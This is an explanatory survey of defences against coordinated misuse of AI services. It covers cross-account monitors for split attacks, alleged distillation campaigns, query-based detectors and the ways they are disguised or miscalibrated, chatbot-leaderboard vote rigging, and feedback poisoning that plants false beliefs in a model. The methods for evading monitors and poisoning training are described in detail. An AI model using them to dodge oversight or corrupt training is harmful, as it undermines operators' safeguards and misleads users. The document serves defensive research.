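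The clusters keep the cost down. If the monitor has stored $N$ conversations, sorting them all into clusters again for each request would take about $N^2$ comparisons, and comparing the new one with every stored conversation would take $N$. With 100,000 conversations in 500 clusters, that is ten billion comparisons for the first method and 100,000 for the second. Comparing the new conversation only with the cluster centres takes 500. The total cost of a request is

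$$T = O(1) + O(dM + M\log M) + q\,C,$$

where the first term is the ordinary monitor, $d$ is the length of an embedding, $M$ is the number of clusters and $C$ is the cost of the second language model. The value of $q$ is 1 if the second model reads the request and 0 if it doesn't. For about 99% of traffic the added delay was negligible. The remaining users mostly have to wait while the second model reads the evidence.

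Grouping conversations by meaning works only if the parts of a project leave enough related evidence. Isak and Dressman's method instead looks for outputs from different sessions, such as pieces of code, that could be combined into something harmful. It gathers these into a small bundle of evidence for a detector to judge. This might connect tasks on quite different subjects if the detector recognises how their outputs fit together.

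### Fifty attacks in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested their monitor on 50 attack tasks taken from security exercises. They built the attacks themselves and hid them among harmless conversations from public collections of programming and web-browsing sessions, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every hostile one. They repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and defined the false-positive rate as the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

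The table compares the new monitor with the ordinary one, which judges each conversation separately. Both used the same language model as a judge.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
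| 100 times | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The advantage is clearest in the last two rows, where the ordinary monitor has to refuse more than twice as many harmless conversations to catch 85% of campaigns.

The new monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, a measure of the slowest detections fell from 37.2 harmful steps with the ordinary monitor to 25.4 with the new one. Part of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, because Brown and colleagues counted a missed campaign as detected at its end. The new monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns, and the ordinary one caught 68.3%.

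Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because its rows for 10 and 100 times as much traffic have different false-positive rates. One likely reason for the narrowing is that large clusters collect suspicious-looking conversations by chance. If 1% of harmless conversations about network tools score above 0.4, a cluster of 100 contains one on average, while a cluster of 1,000 contains ten, which could be enough to trigger a review. The operator then has to raise the threshold for review, and a small campaign may no longer reach it.

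Real traffic could be much harder than either test because hostile conversations may be rarer. Even with 100 times as much harmless traffic, about 1% of the test conversations were hostile. One example in the paper mixes 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse 400 harmless conversations, so at most 40% of the conversations it refused would be hostile. If only 1 conversation in 100,000 were hostile, that share would fall below 0.1%. The 1.47% rate is about 30 times the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's latest classifier would have refused, though the two systems were designed to detect different things. Brown and colleagues deliberately used a strict policy that treats security exercises as forbidden, so a more permissive policy might produce fewer false alarms.

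Six red-teamers also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. They found ways to delay detection and cause false alarms, so Brown and colleagues revised the design. For example, the final version compares a request with several related clusters instead of just one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

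The monitor was also unexpectedly useful against ordinary jailbreaks. People who try to jailbreak a model often reuse variations of one prompt, even after changing accounts, so the second language model could process several attempts together. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More activity within the same conversation helped only at first.

The second language model reads text written by attackers, so it is also a target for prompt injection. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which red-teamers tried to manipulate it this way.

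### The privacy cost

A stateful monitor has to store information about past requests, whereas a detector that judges one request at a time can delete each one after scoring it. Because attacks are rare, most of the stored information comes from honest users. Chen and colleagues warned that storing users' queries for longer than strictly necessary creates a privacy risk, which was one of their reasons for storing embeddings rather than images.

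Blacklight offers more privacy because its hash function is practically impossible to reverse, so someone who stole the fingerprints could not reconstruct the photos. The operator also mixes a secret random value into each hash and changes that value whenever the store is emptied, perhaps once a day. The published version of *Blacklight* (2022) extends the method to text classification.

Hashes are good at finding near-copies but cannot show that two differently worded requests belong to the same project. To link such requests, a monitor needs a representation of their meaning, and that representation also reveals something about what users were discussing. Brown and colleagues' monitor goes further and stores excerpts of the conversations, labelled by session, for a language model to read. They do not discuss how this affects privacy.

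Linking conversations across accounts can expose the private conversations of people who have done nothing suspicious. Suppose a company's security engineer asks for help testing a login page, and an attacker later asks something similar from another account. The monitor may put both conversations in the same cluster and show the engineer's to the language model as evidence about the attacker. If the model refuses the attacker's request and an employee of the system's operator checks the decision, that employee may also read the engineer's conversation, which could contain the company's code or details of an unfixed security flaw.

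Linking accounts can also reveal that they belong to the same person. A journalist might use a separate account to research a sensitive story, or a patient to ask about an illness. An operator looking for coordinated attackers would have reason to connect those accounts, even if their owner deliberately kept them apart.

The operator can reduce these risks by storing only conversations above some suspiciousness score, limiting who can read them and deleting them quickly. But each of these measures can remove evidence. The early tasks in a divided attack may have very low scores, and if the monitor doesn't store them, it cannot connect them with later ones. Quick deletion does little to weaken Blacklight, because its attackers need so many queries. Li and colleagues estimated that even with a daily reset, the fastest of their attacks would take about three years. But a divided attack may need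 only a few dozen requests. If the attacker sends one a day and the operator deletes conversations after a week, the monitor can never compare more than about seven of them.

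## Telling a coordinated campaign from a crowd of ordinary users

A company that wants to copy a rival's model by distillation can spread its questions over thousands of accounts that each look like a normal customer's. Such campaigns are hard to recognise from traffic because ordinary users also behave alike when they share a task, a script or a trend (benign coordination). Accounts that send similar questions may belong to students with the same homework deadline or to employees of one firm who all paste the same template.

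### Alleged copying campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, copied Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders cannot check this claim against the traffic records, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses.

Anthropic gives different evidence for each campaign:

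- DeepSeek's accounts allegedly sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Metadata, meaning the technical details that accompany a request, pointed to specific researchers.
- Moonshot allegedly used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the coordination harder to detect. Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- Metadata and technical infrastructure pointed to MiniMax, and the timing fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours.

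The wording of the requests mattered too. Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is harmless by itself, but becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) alleges that operators affiliated with Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. According to the report, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak, and the operators' software added one fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Such a prompt would make the accounts easy to link, though Anthropic doesn't say that it found them this way.

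Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. It does not explain how it discovered this network. In general, it looks for metadata and irregular activity that mark an account as part of a proxy service reselling access to Claude, then tries to identify the organisation behind the traffic.

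OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, beginning in early July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI logged 16,000 requests with a telltale pattern from more than 4,000 users. It placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot.

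Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but that was before the September allegations. Anthropic also accuses Zhipu (Z.ai), which did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in October.

These campaigns differed widely in how heavily they used each account. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 850 exchanges per account on its busiest days, enough that a simple volume check could catch it. The Moonshot relay averaged about six per account per day. In OpenAI's case, there were only about four suspicious requests per account in total, fewer than many honest customers send.

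The companies can report only the campaigns they noticed, so their reports can't be used to estimate what share goes undetected. The companies appear to have relied heavily on metadata to detect those campaigns. A careful attacker can hide or falsify metadata, which may leave the operator with only the queries as evidence.

### What the companies changed

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced new defences against data harvesting from Claude. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the company's claims that they cut the harvested data by about 90% to 99%, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and restricts persistent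 abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

The claimed reduction presumably covers only extraction that Anthropic can recognise, so it would leave out any campaign the company missed.

OpenAI published its own description in November. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts at once, totaling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Linking accounts wrongly does more harm when the whole network is banned, because one mistake can cut off many honest customers.

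To test why attackers want a model's hidden reasoning, OpenAI also trained two copies of a small model, one on full reasoning and the other on the summaries and answers that users can see. 新智元 reports that the copy trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the reasoning therefore reduces what a copying campaign can gain, even if the campaign goes undetected.

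### A monitor that uses only queries

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a preprint by an independent researcher, assumes that metadata has failed to link the accounts. The operator still has every query and knows which account sent it. Once a week, the monitor looks for a group of accounts that is more unusual as a group than any it would expect from ordinary users:

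1. It converts every query into an embedding and combines each account's embeddings into a fingerprint.
2. It compares the fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks.
3. It builds a matrix showing which accounts deviate from that traffic in the same way, and uses the matrix to select a group.
4. It scores the group and raises an alarm if the score exceeds nearly all the scores from past weeks.

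The fingerprint of an account $a$ with queries $x_1,\dots,x_{n_a}$ consists of sums of the form

$$\rho_a(\omega_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n_a} e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega_j\cdot\phi(x_i)},$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is a query's embedding and $\omega_j$ is one of 300 randomly chosen frequencies. Each term is like an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on the embedding. Similar queries give arrows that point in similar directions and add up, while unrelated queries give arrows that mostly cancel. Twenty nearly identical queries produce a sum with a length close to 20, compared with about 4.5 for twenty unrelated ones. Together, the sums record which subjects an account keeps returning to.

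The monitor then removes what is normal for everyone:

$$y_a=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\frac{\rho_a-n_a\mu}{\sqrt{n_a}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of single-query fingerprints from the previous four weeks. As with Mahalanobis distance, a deviation counts for less in directions where ordinary traffic varies a lot. If many people have been asking about tax returns for a month, an account that does the same hardly stands out. Dividing by $\sqrt{n_a}$ makes busy and quiet accounts comparable.

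To compare accounts with each other, the monitor stacks these vectors into a matrix $Y$, with one row per account, and calculates the cross-account matrix

$$C=\frac{YY^{\top}}{r},$$

where $r$ is the length of each vector. The entry $C_{ab}$ is large if accounts $a$ and $b$ both deviate strongly from normal traffic and do so in the same direction. The leading eigenvector of $C$ is the list of weights $v$, with squares adding up to 1, that maximises

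$$\sum_{a,b} v_a v_b\, C_{ab}.$$

The maximum is the leading eigenvalue. Accounts that deviate together tend to have large weights, so the monitor selects the smallest group of accounts whose weights add up to half the total.

### Removing each account's own term

The sum above also includes the terms with $a=b$, which measure how unusual each account is by itself. A single user who asks only about chemistry homework can therefore receive nearly all the weight, even though nobody else behaves that way.

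Suppose three colluding accounts have the vector (3, 0) and the chemistry student has (0, 10). With the student first, the matrix of products is

$$YY^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}100&0&0&0\\0&9&9&9\\0&9&9&9\\0&9&9&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Putting all the weight on the student gives 100, while dividing it equally among the colluders gives 27, so the leading eigenvector selects the student.

Khilar fixed this by "hollowing" the matrix. The monitor subtracts the average vector of all accounts, which gives $\tilde Y$, then removes the diagonal and divides by the lengths of the vectors:

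$$R_c=\Delta^{-1/2}\big(\tilde Y\tilde Y^{\top}-\Delta\big)\Delta^{-1/2},\qquad \Delta=\operatorname{diag}\big(\lVert\tilde y_a\rVert^2\big).$$

Each remaining entry is the cosine of the angle between two accounts' vectors. In the example, leaving out the subtraction of the average to keep the numbers simple, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&1&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The student now contributes nothing, and the colluders give a maximum of 2, so the leading eigenvector selects them. It would still select them if a disguise halved their vectors to (1.5, 0), because halving doesn't change their direction. In real traffic, each vector also contains random variation, which matters more as the shared deviation shrinks. Disguise therefore still lowers the detection rate, but by less than with the original matrix.

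### Scoring the group

The leading eigenvector always points to some group, even in a week without a campaign. The monitor therefore scores the selected group $G$ on how its queries cluster at two scales:

$$T(G)=\ln \bar S_{4}(G)-\ln \bar S_{0.5}(G).$$

$\bar S_4$ measures how concentrated the group's queries are on broad subjects, and $\bar S_{0.5}$ measures how many are nearly identical. Both equal 1 for unrelated queries. A group with $\bar S_4 = 40$ and $\bar S_{0.5} = 1.5$ scores 3.3. A group with $\bar S_4 = 40$ and $\bar S_{0.5} = 20$, which might be office workers pasting a template, scores only 0.7.

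Tests contradicted Khilar's theory for choosing this score, which was that artificially generated questions cover one subject without repeating themselves. Repeating each question in four different wordings cut the detection rate only from 88% to 80%, and the monitor caught questions written by people more often than generated ones. The score remained useful because its normal range was fairly stable from week to week.

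The alarm threshold is based on whole weeks of past traffic. Shuffling queries or accounts to imitate normal traffic would break up the classes and office teams that the threshold has to allow for, so the monitor would raise too many alarms.

### Results on ChatGPT conversations

The data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each anonymised internet address as an account. The monitor was developed on data from April 2023 to April 2024, with the last 24 weeks used for testing. Khilar then ran the finished monitor once on data from 17 later weeks, which had not been used to design it.

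For each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced 50 ordinary ones. Each sent about 33 prompts a week to match the volume of a typical user, for a total of about 1,640. Most of the prompts were maths problems from a public training dataset. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and did not raise one on the same traffic without it.

The table gives results for the 17 later weeks. The third detector scores up to 20 groups from the hollowed matrix and keeps the highest score.

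| Traffic added | Original matrix | Hollowed matrix | Hollowed, several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Disguised campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Most covert campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless maths evaluation from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless maths evaluation from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All three detectors did well on plain campaigns. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none of them in the development weeks. Only the hollowed matrix still worked when attackers disguised the campaign. Its detection rate was 50% to 57% across different versions of the campaign. The rate rose to 89% with another embedding model, and to 96% when the monitor covered every account with at least five queries that week (260 to 469 accounts).

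An alarm gives an investigator a good starting point but does not identify the whole campaign. In the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts flagged using the original matrix were colluders, but they made up only 12% to 31% of all colluders.

The false-alarm rate of about 2% is uncertain, because only two or three of the 17 weeks had any false alarms. Some attacks also sharply reduced detection. The worst corrupted the monitor's calibration and cut the hollowed detector's detection rate from 98% to 32%.

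To measure what the attacker would gain, Khilar also trained a small language model on the questions and answers each campaign would collect. A plain campaign of 3,000 questions raised the model's score on school maths problems by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points. Avoiding detection therefore reduced the gain by 58%, at least for a model that could hardly do maths beforehand. Another model, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from the first 100 questions and no more from 900, so disguise did not reduce its gain. The test had only 400 problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 problems.

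### When colluders are rare

In those tests, colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would make up 0.05%. When colluders were 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near the intended rate.

The main difficulty was selecting the right accounts. In tests with up to 10,000 accounts, the detector with the original matrix caught every campaign when colluders were 20% of accounts and none when they were 0.5%. The colluders would have scored above the threshold every time if the detector had selected them, but harmless groups had more weight in the matrix.

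Scoring several groups found 93% to 100% of the plain campaigns in these larger populations. However, Khilar had to set the thresholds using the weeks under test, which an operator cannot do. The best threshold set from past data gave false alarms in 5% of cases instead of 1%. These populations also combined accounts from different weeks, which removed much of the benign coordination found in real traffic.

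The monitor worked much better when combined with metadata. If the operator had already linked 30% of the colluders, adding the 50 accounts most similar to them in the hollowed matrix recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. That test also used favourable thresholds and assumed the operator knew the size of the campaign. Even so, extending a known network looks more realistic than discovering one from queries alone.

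Tests on a company's own records could change these results in either direction. WildChat contains consumer chats, whereas the alleged campaigns often used APIs. Internet addresses don't reliably identify individuals, because people can share an address or use several. Khilar also left out most accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, so the monitor might never have examined the accounts in OpenAI's case. To its credit, the study reports 184 predictions that Khilar wrote down before running the experiments, including the 74 that failed.

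### Comparing the week's traffic as a whole

A simpler approach ignores the accounts. In 2026, Liu, Guo and Dong proposed pooling the queries from a period of traffic and comparing them with earlier harmless traffic using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two samples differ. Khilar implemented a version that compares 2,000 queries from the current week with 20 batches of 500 older queries.

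The next table compares its results on the 24 development weeks with those of the detector that uses the original matrix. Both detectors had thresholds meant to produce false alarms in 1% of cases.

| Prompts used in the campaign | Original matrix | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 93% | 60% |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 32% |
| Generated tasks on many subjects | 1% | 1% |
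| Real users' prompts on a narrow subject | 12% | 27% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.7% | 11.6% |

For the maths campaign, an alarm from the original matrix multiplies the odds of a campaign by roughly 130, while an alarm from the MMD test multiplies them by about five. If 1 week in 100 contained such a campaign, a little over half of the original matrix's alarms would be real, compared with about 1 in 20 of the MMD test's.

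Most of this difference comes from the threshold. When Khilar set both thresholds on the test weeks to give exactly 1% false alarms, the original matrix caught 80% of maths campaigns and the MMD test caught 58%. The MMD test had the higher AUROC, at 0.94 against 0.88, so it separates campaigns from normal weeks quite well on average. But a week's overall traffic also changes for harmless reasons, so a threshold set on past weeks soon goes out of date.

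The comparison comes from the designer of the competing monitor and does not include the 17 later weeks. Khilar also cites Liu and colleagues' own experiments, in which attackers who adapted to the MMD test became harder to detect, but the accuracy of the model they trained fell from 76.4% to about 67%.

### How harmless groups raise the threshold

Every detector that looks for unusual groups has to tolerate the most unusual harmless one. If an operator accepts false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of campaign-free weeks, the threshold must be at least

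$$B_\alpha=\inf\Big\{\tau:\;P_0\big(\max_{G\ \text{harmless}} T(G)\le\tau\big)\ge 1-\alpha\Big\},$$

where $P_0$ refers to weeks without a campaign. With $\alpha$ at 1%, this is the score that the most distinctive harmless group stays below in 99 weeks out of 100. Khilar calls it the benign-coordination barrier. A campaign is visible only if it scores higher, so a detector that works on one service may fail on another where customers behave more alike.

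A campaign should be harder to detect among more harmless groups, because the threshold has to rise to limit false alarms. Suppose a service has 50 harmless groups a week, with independent scores. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, each group may exceed the threshold only about once in 5,000 weeks. With 5,000 groups, the limit is about once in 500,000. In Khilar's measurements, however, the threshold for the two-scale score stayed roughly level as the population grew. The calculation is still a reason not to assume that a threshold from a small test will suit a large service.

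A single cluster of harmless accounts with similar queries can be enough to hide a campaign. In a simulation by Khilar, 100 accounts queried an image classifier, and several detectors at first caught every attack by measuring how concentrated the queries were. Khilar then added clusters of ten harmless accounts that sent half their queries on one narrow subject. These clusters had concentration values of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the attacks, and detection fell to zero once there was about one cluster per test.

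Operators can measure benign coordination in their own records, for example by dividing the leading eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix by its value after shuffling the queries among accounts. A ratio of 1 means the accounts are no more alike than expected by chance. In WildChat, Khilar found a ratio of 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones, so the ratio can nearly double within a year on the same service.

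### A limit that applies to every test

A harmless group may also behave exactly like a campaign. Suppose that such a group appears in a share $\pi$ of campaign-free weeks, independently of the other traffic, and call this event $E$. If its queries have the same statistical distribution as the campaign's, a week with the campaign looks just like a campaign-free week in which $E$ occurred. Any test based on the queries must then react to both equally often:

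$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{campaign})=P_0(\text{alarm}\mid E).$$

The test may raise an alarm in at most a share $\alpha$ of campaign-free weeks, and those alarms include the ones that occur together with $E$:

$$\alpha\;\ge\;P_0(\text{alarm})\;\ge\;P_0(\text{alarm and }E)\;=\;\pi\,P_0(\text{alarm}\mid E).$$

Dividing by $\pi$ gives the law-matching bound:

$$\text{detection rate}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

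With $\alpha$ at 1% and $\pi$ at 20%, the test can detect at most 5% of campaigns. In 1,000 campaign-free weeks, 200 contain the harmless group, and the operator accepts ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in those 200 weeks, the test flags the group only 5% of the time, so it flags an identical campaign at the same rate.

If the harmless group appears in only 1% of weeks, the ceiling on the chance of an alarm during a campaign is 100%, so it has no effect. If the group appears every week, the ceiling is 1%, and an alarm is no more likely during a campaign than at any other time.

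The proof doesn't depend on how the test works, so a better embedding or a larger matrix cannot raise the limit. Comparing several models' answers cannot raise it either, because the harmless group and the campaign send the same kinds of queries, and the models disagree equally often about both. Only information from outside the queries, such as payment records, can distinguish the campaign from the harmless group.

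### Relays and customers who run evaluations

A relay could come close to the worst case because its requests come from ordinary users. If each relaying account behaved just like a normal customer, harmless traffic that looks the same would be present every week, and no test based on queries could detect the relay at a rate higher than the test's false-alarm rate.

Real relays may not match ordinary accounts so closely. A relay that sends several customers' requests through one account might change subjects more abruptly than one person would, for example from a legal question to a recipe to a programming error. One that forwards only difficult requests would have an unusual mix of subjects. Khilar did not simulate relays, so we can't tell from this study how visible such differences are. Anthropic found the alleged Moonshot relay, but may have used metadata, which the bound does not cover.

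Customers evaluating a model can be hard to tell apart from people copying it. A firm choosing between AI products may send each of them thousands of test questions, perhaps from several accounts at once, and someone copying the model may send the same questions. They differ in what they do with the answers, which the operator cannot observe.

In the later weeks, the hollowed detector raised an alarm every time ten harmless accounts worked through a set of school maths problems. If a customer did this in one week out of five, at least 20% of campaign-free weeks would set off an alarm, instead of the 2% that Khilar measured on consumer chats. Raising the threshold enough to prevent those alarms would also make the detector miss any campaign that looked the same. Evaluations on a broad range of subjects set off the detector with the original matrix less often, in 2% to 7% of the development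 weeks.

An operator could invite customers to register their evaluations and leave registered traffic out of the test. If that reduced the share of weeks with an unexplained evaluation from 20% to 5%, the ceiling on detection would rise from 5% to 20%. But an attacker could register too, so the operator would have to verify who the customers are.

### Slowing some accounts to see whether others react

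An operator can also test whether two groups of accounts are coordinated by slowing one of them. If they share a project, the work may shift to the other group. Anthropic said it saw a similar shift when it banned one pool of accounts and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Khilar turned this into a statistical test. The operator selects a suspicious group to slow down and a separate group to watch, then decides at random in which of 12 weeks to slow the first group. Excluding the schedules that slow it every week or never leaves $2^{12}-2=4{,}094$ possibilities. The test statistic $V$ measures how much busier the second group is when the first is slow. The p-value is the share of all possible schedules that would have given a value at least as large as the one observed:

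$$p=\frac{\#\{Z' : V(Z')\ge V(Z)\}}{4{,}094},$$

where $Z$ is the schedule the operator used and $Z'$ runs through all of them. If the second group does not react to the slowdowns, a small p-value is unlikely, whatever else is happening in the traffic. The test needs no history of normal weeks, so an attacker cannot corrupt its calibration.

In simulations based on WildChat, the test caught every campaign that reassigned the delayed work to accounts under observation. Campaigns that did not reassign it lost 40% of their throughput. An honest team of 20 accounts that shared a queue of work also triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs, because its members took over each other's tasks too. At realistic thresholds, the operator would have slowed about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. Running the test over 12 weekly periods would also take almost three months.

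## Detecting planted votes, feedback and documents

Some AI systems combine contributions from many people or sources. Public rankings of chatbots combine votes, companies train models on users' ratings, and chatbots with web search draw their answers from several documents. A campaign against such a system usually supplies contributions that support each other, so the warning sign is often too much agreement among contributions.

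### How a chatbot ranking works

Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena), the best-known ranking, sends each visitor's prompt to two random models, hides their names and asks which answer is better. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores $Q_i$ and $Q_j$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(Q_j-Q_i)/400}}.$$

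A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. The site chooses the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. Because it fits all the scores together, a vote between two models can also change a third model's score. If B starts losing to C, for example, A's earlier wins over B count for less.

Partisan voting is still possible when the names are hidden if voters can recognize a model's answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could tell whether a particular model had written an answer, with over 95% accuracy for most models. They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from real votes, with an attacker who voted only on pairs that seemed to include the target model.

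| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues say that moving a model by one place in the ranking takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but the third row is an exception. The attacker submits far more prompts than votes because the target model rarely appears among so many models.

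Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who votes on every pair, because any vote can affect the target model's ranking. With 20,000 votes, this raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target. They report that some rankings improve after only hundreds of votes. Their vote counts include every pair, so they correspond to the last column of the table. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places. *InterPol* (2026) estimates that also voting against higher-ranked rivals cuts the number of prompts needed to move one model from fifth to first from 45,800 to 22,200.

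All these attacks were simulated, and Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. A small change in rank is also poor evidence of manipulation. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that the order at the top can depend on a handful of votes.

### Comparing a voter with the public

Huang and colleagues propose a likelihood test for individual voters. The null hypothesis is that the voter chooses as the public does. Past votes give the probability $P(x_i)$ that an ordinary voter would make choice $x_i$, and the test measures how surprising the voter's $n$ choices are as a whole:

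$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i).$$

The operator then simulates many ordinary voters. The test flags a voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters have a $T$ at least as high.

Suppose the public prefers a certain model in 30% of its comparisons. A voter who chooses it in three of ten comparisons has a $T$ of 12.2, while one who chooses it in all ten has a $T$ of 24.1. Only about six in a million ordinary voters would reach 24.1.

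When the public is evenly divided, the statistic cannot detect a voter who favours one model in all ten votes, because any ten votes give the same $T$ of 13.9. A simple count would expose that voter, because only about 1 ordinary voter in 1,000 would choose that model ten times out of ten. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recommends looking for voters whose choices always help the same model.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the likelihood test caught careless attackers, but those who knew about it could easily evade it. Min and colleagues confirmed this with one of their own attacks, which kept more than 85% of its effect while the detection rate fell to 20%. Publishing slightly noisy scores made adaptive attackers easier to detect but also made the leaderboard less accurate. The test also flags about 1% of honest voters, or about 1,000 people on a site with 100,000.

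Testing voters separately works less well when one attacker has many accounts. Min and colleagues therefore tried discarding individual votes that contradicted a strong public preference. Their strictest setting discarded votes against any model expected to win more than 70% of the time, but their attacks still raised a model by six or seven places, instead of about ten. If 75% of people prefer A to B, this filter also discards the honest votes of the 25% who prefer B.

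Since they could not prevent manipulation completely, Huang and colleagues looked for ways to make it expensive. If an attack needs $N$ actions and each account allows $m$, its cost is

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Without any defences, an attacker would pay about $440 for the classifier that identifies the target, and almost nothing else. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. Requiring a login with a verified email address or phone number makes each account more expensive.

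All those accounts would have to favour the same model, so they might be detectable as a group. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) suggests flagging sudden increases in votes for particular models. But benign coordination around a popular new release could produce the same increase. *Leaderboard Hacking* also acknowledges that manipulation remains hard to detect when a group of users shares the work.

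### Training on users' ratings

Chatbots often ask users to rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company can store the prompt $x$, the answer $y$ and the rating $f$, and use these records the next time it updates the model. One training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), minimises the average of

$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r(x,y)-z_0(x)\,]\big), \qquad r(x,y)=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

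Here $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities of the answer under the updated and original models. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly ratings count, and $z_0$ measures how far the model has changed overall. Training makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

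In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant false information this way. Users can't write the model's answers, so the simulated attacker chose prompts that led the model to sometimes make the false claim, then approved the answers that contained it. In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The model was Zephyr 7B, a small open model.

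When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement, training raised the share of false choices from 5% to 65% for a made-up animal and from 34% to 81% for fake financial news. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who checked only overall ability would not notice the change in its choices.

Adding honest ratings did not help much. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that planted ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ones push it in unrelated directions. If every push has length 1, 100 identical pushes add up to a length of 100, about the same as 10,000 unrelated pushes.

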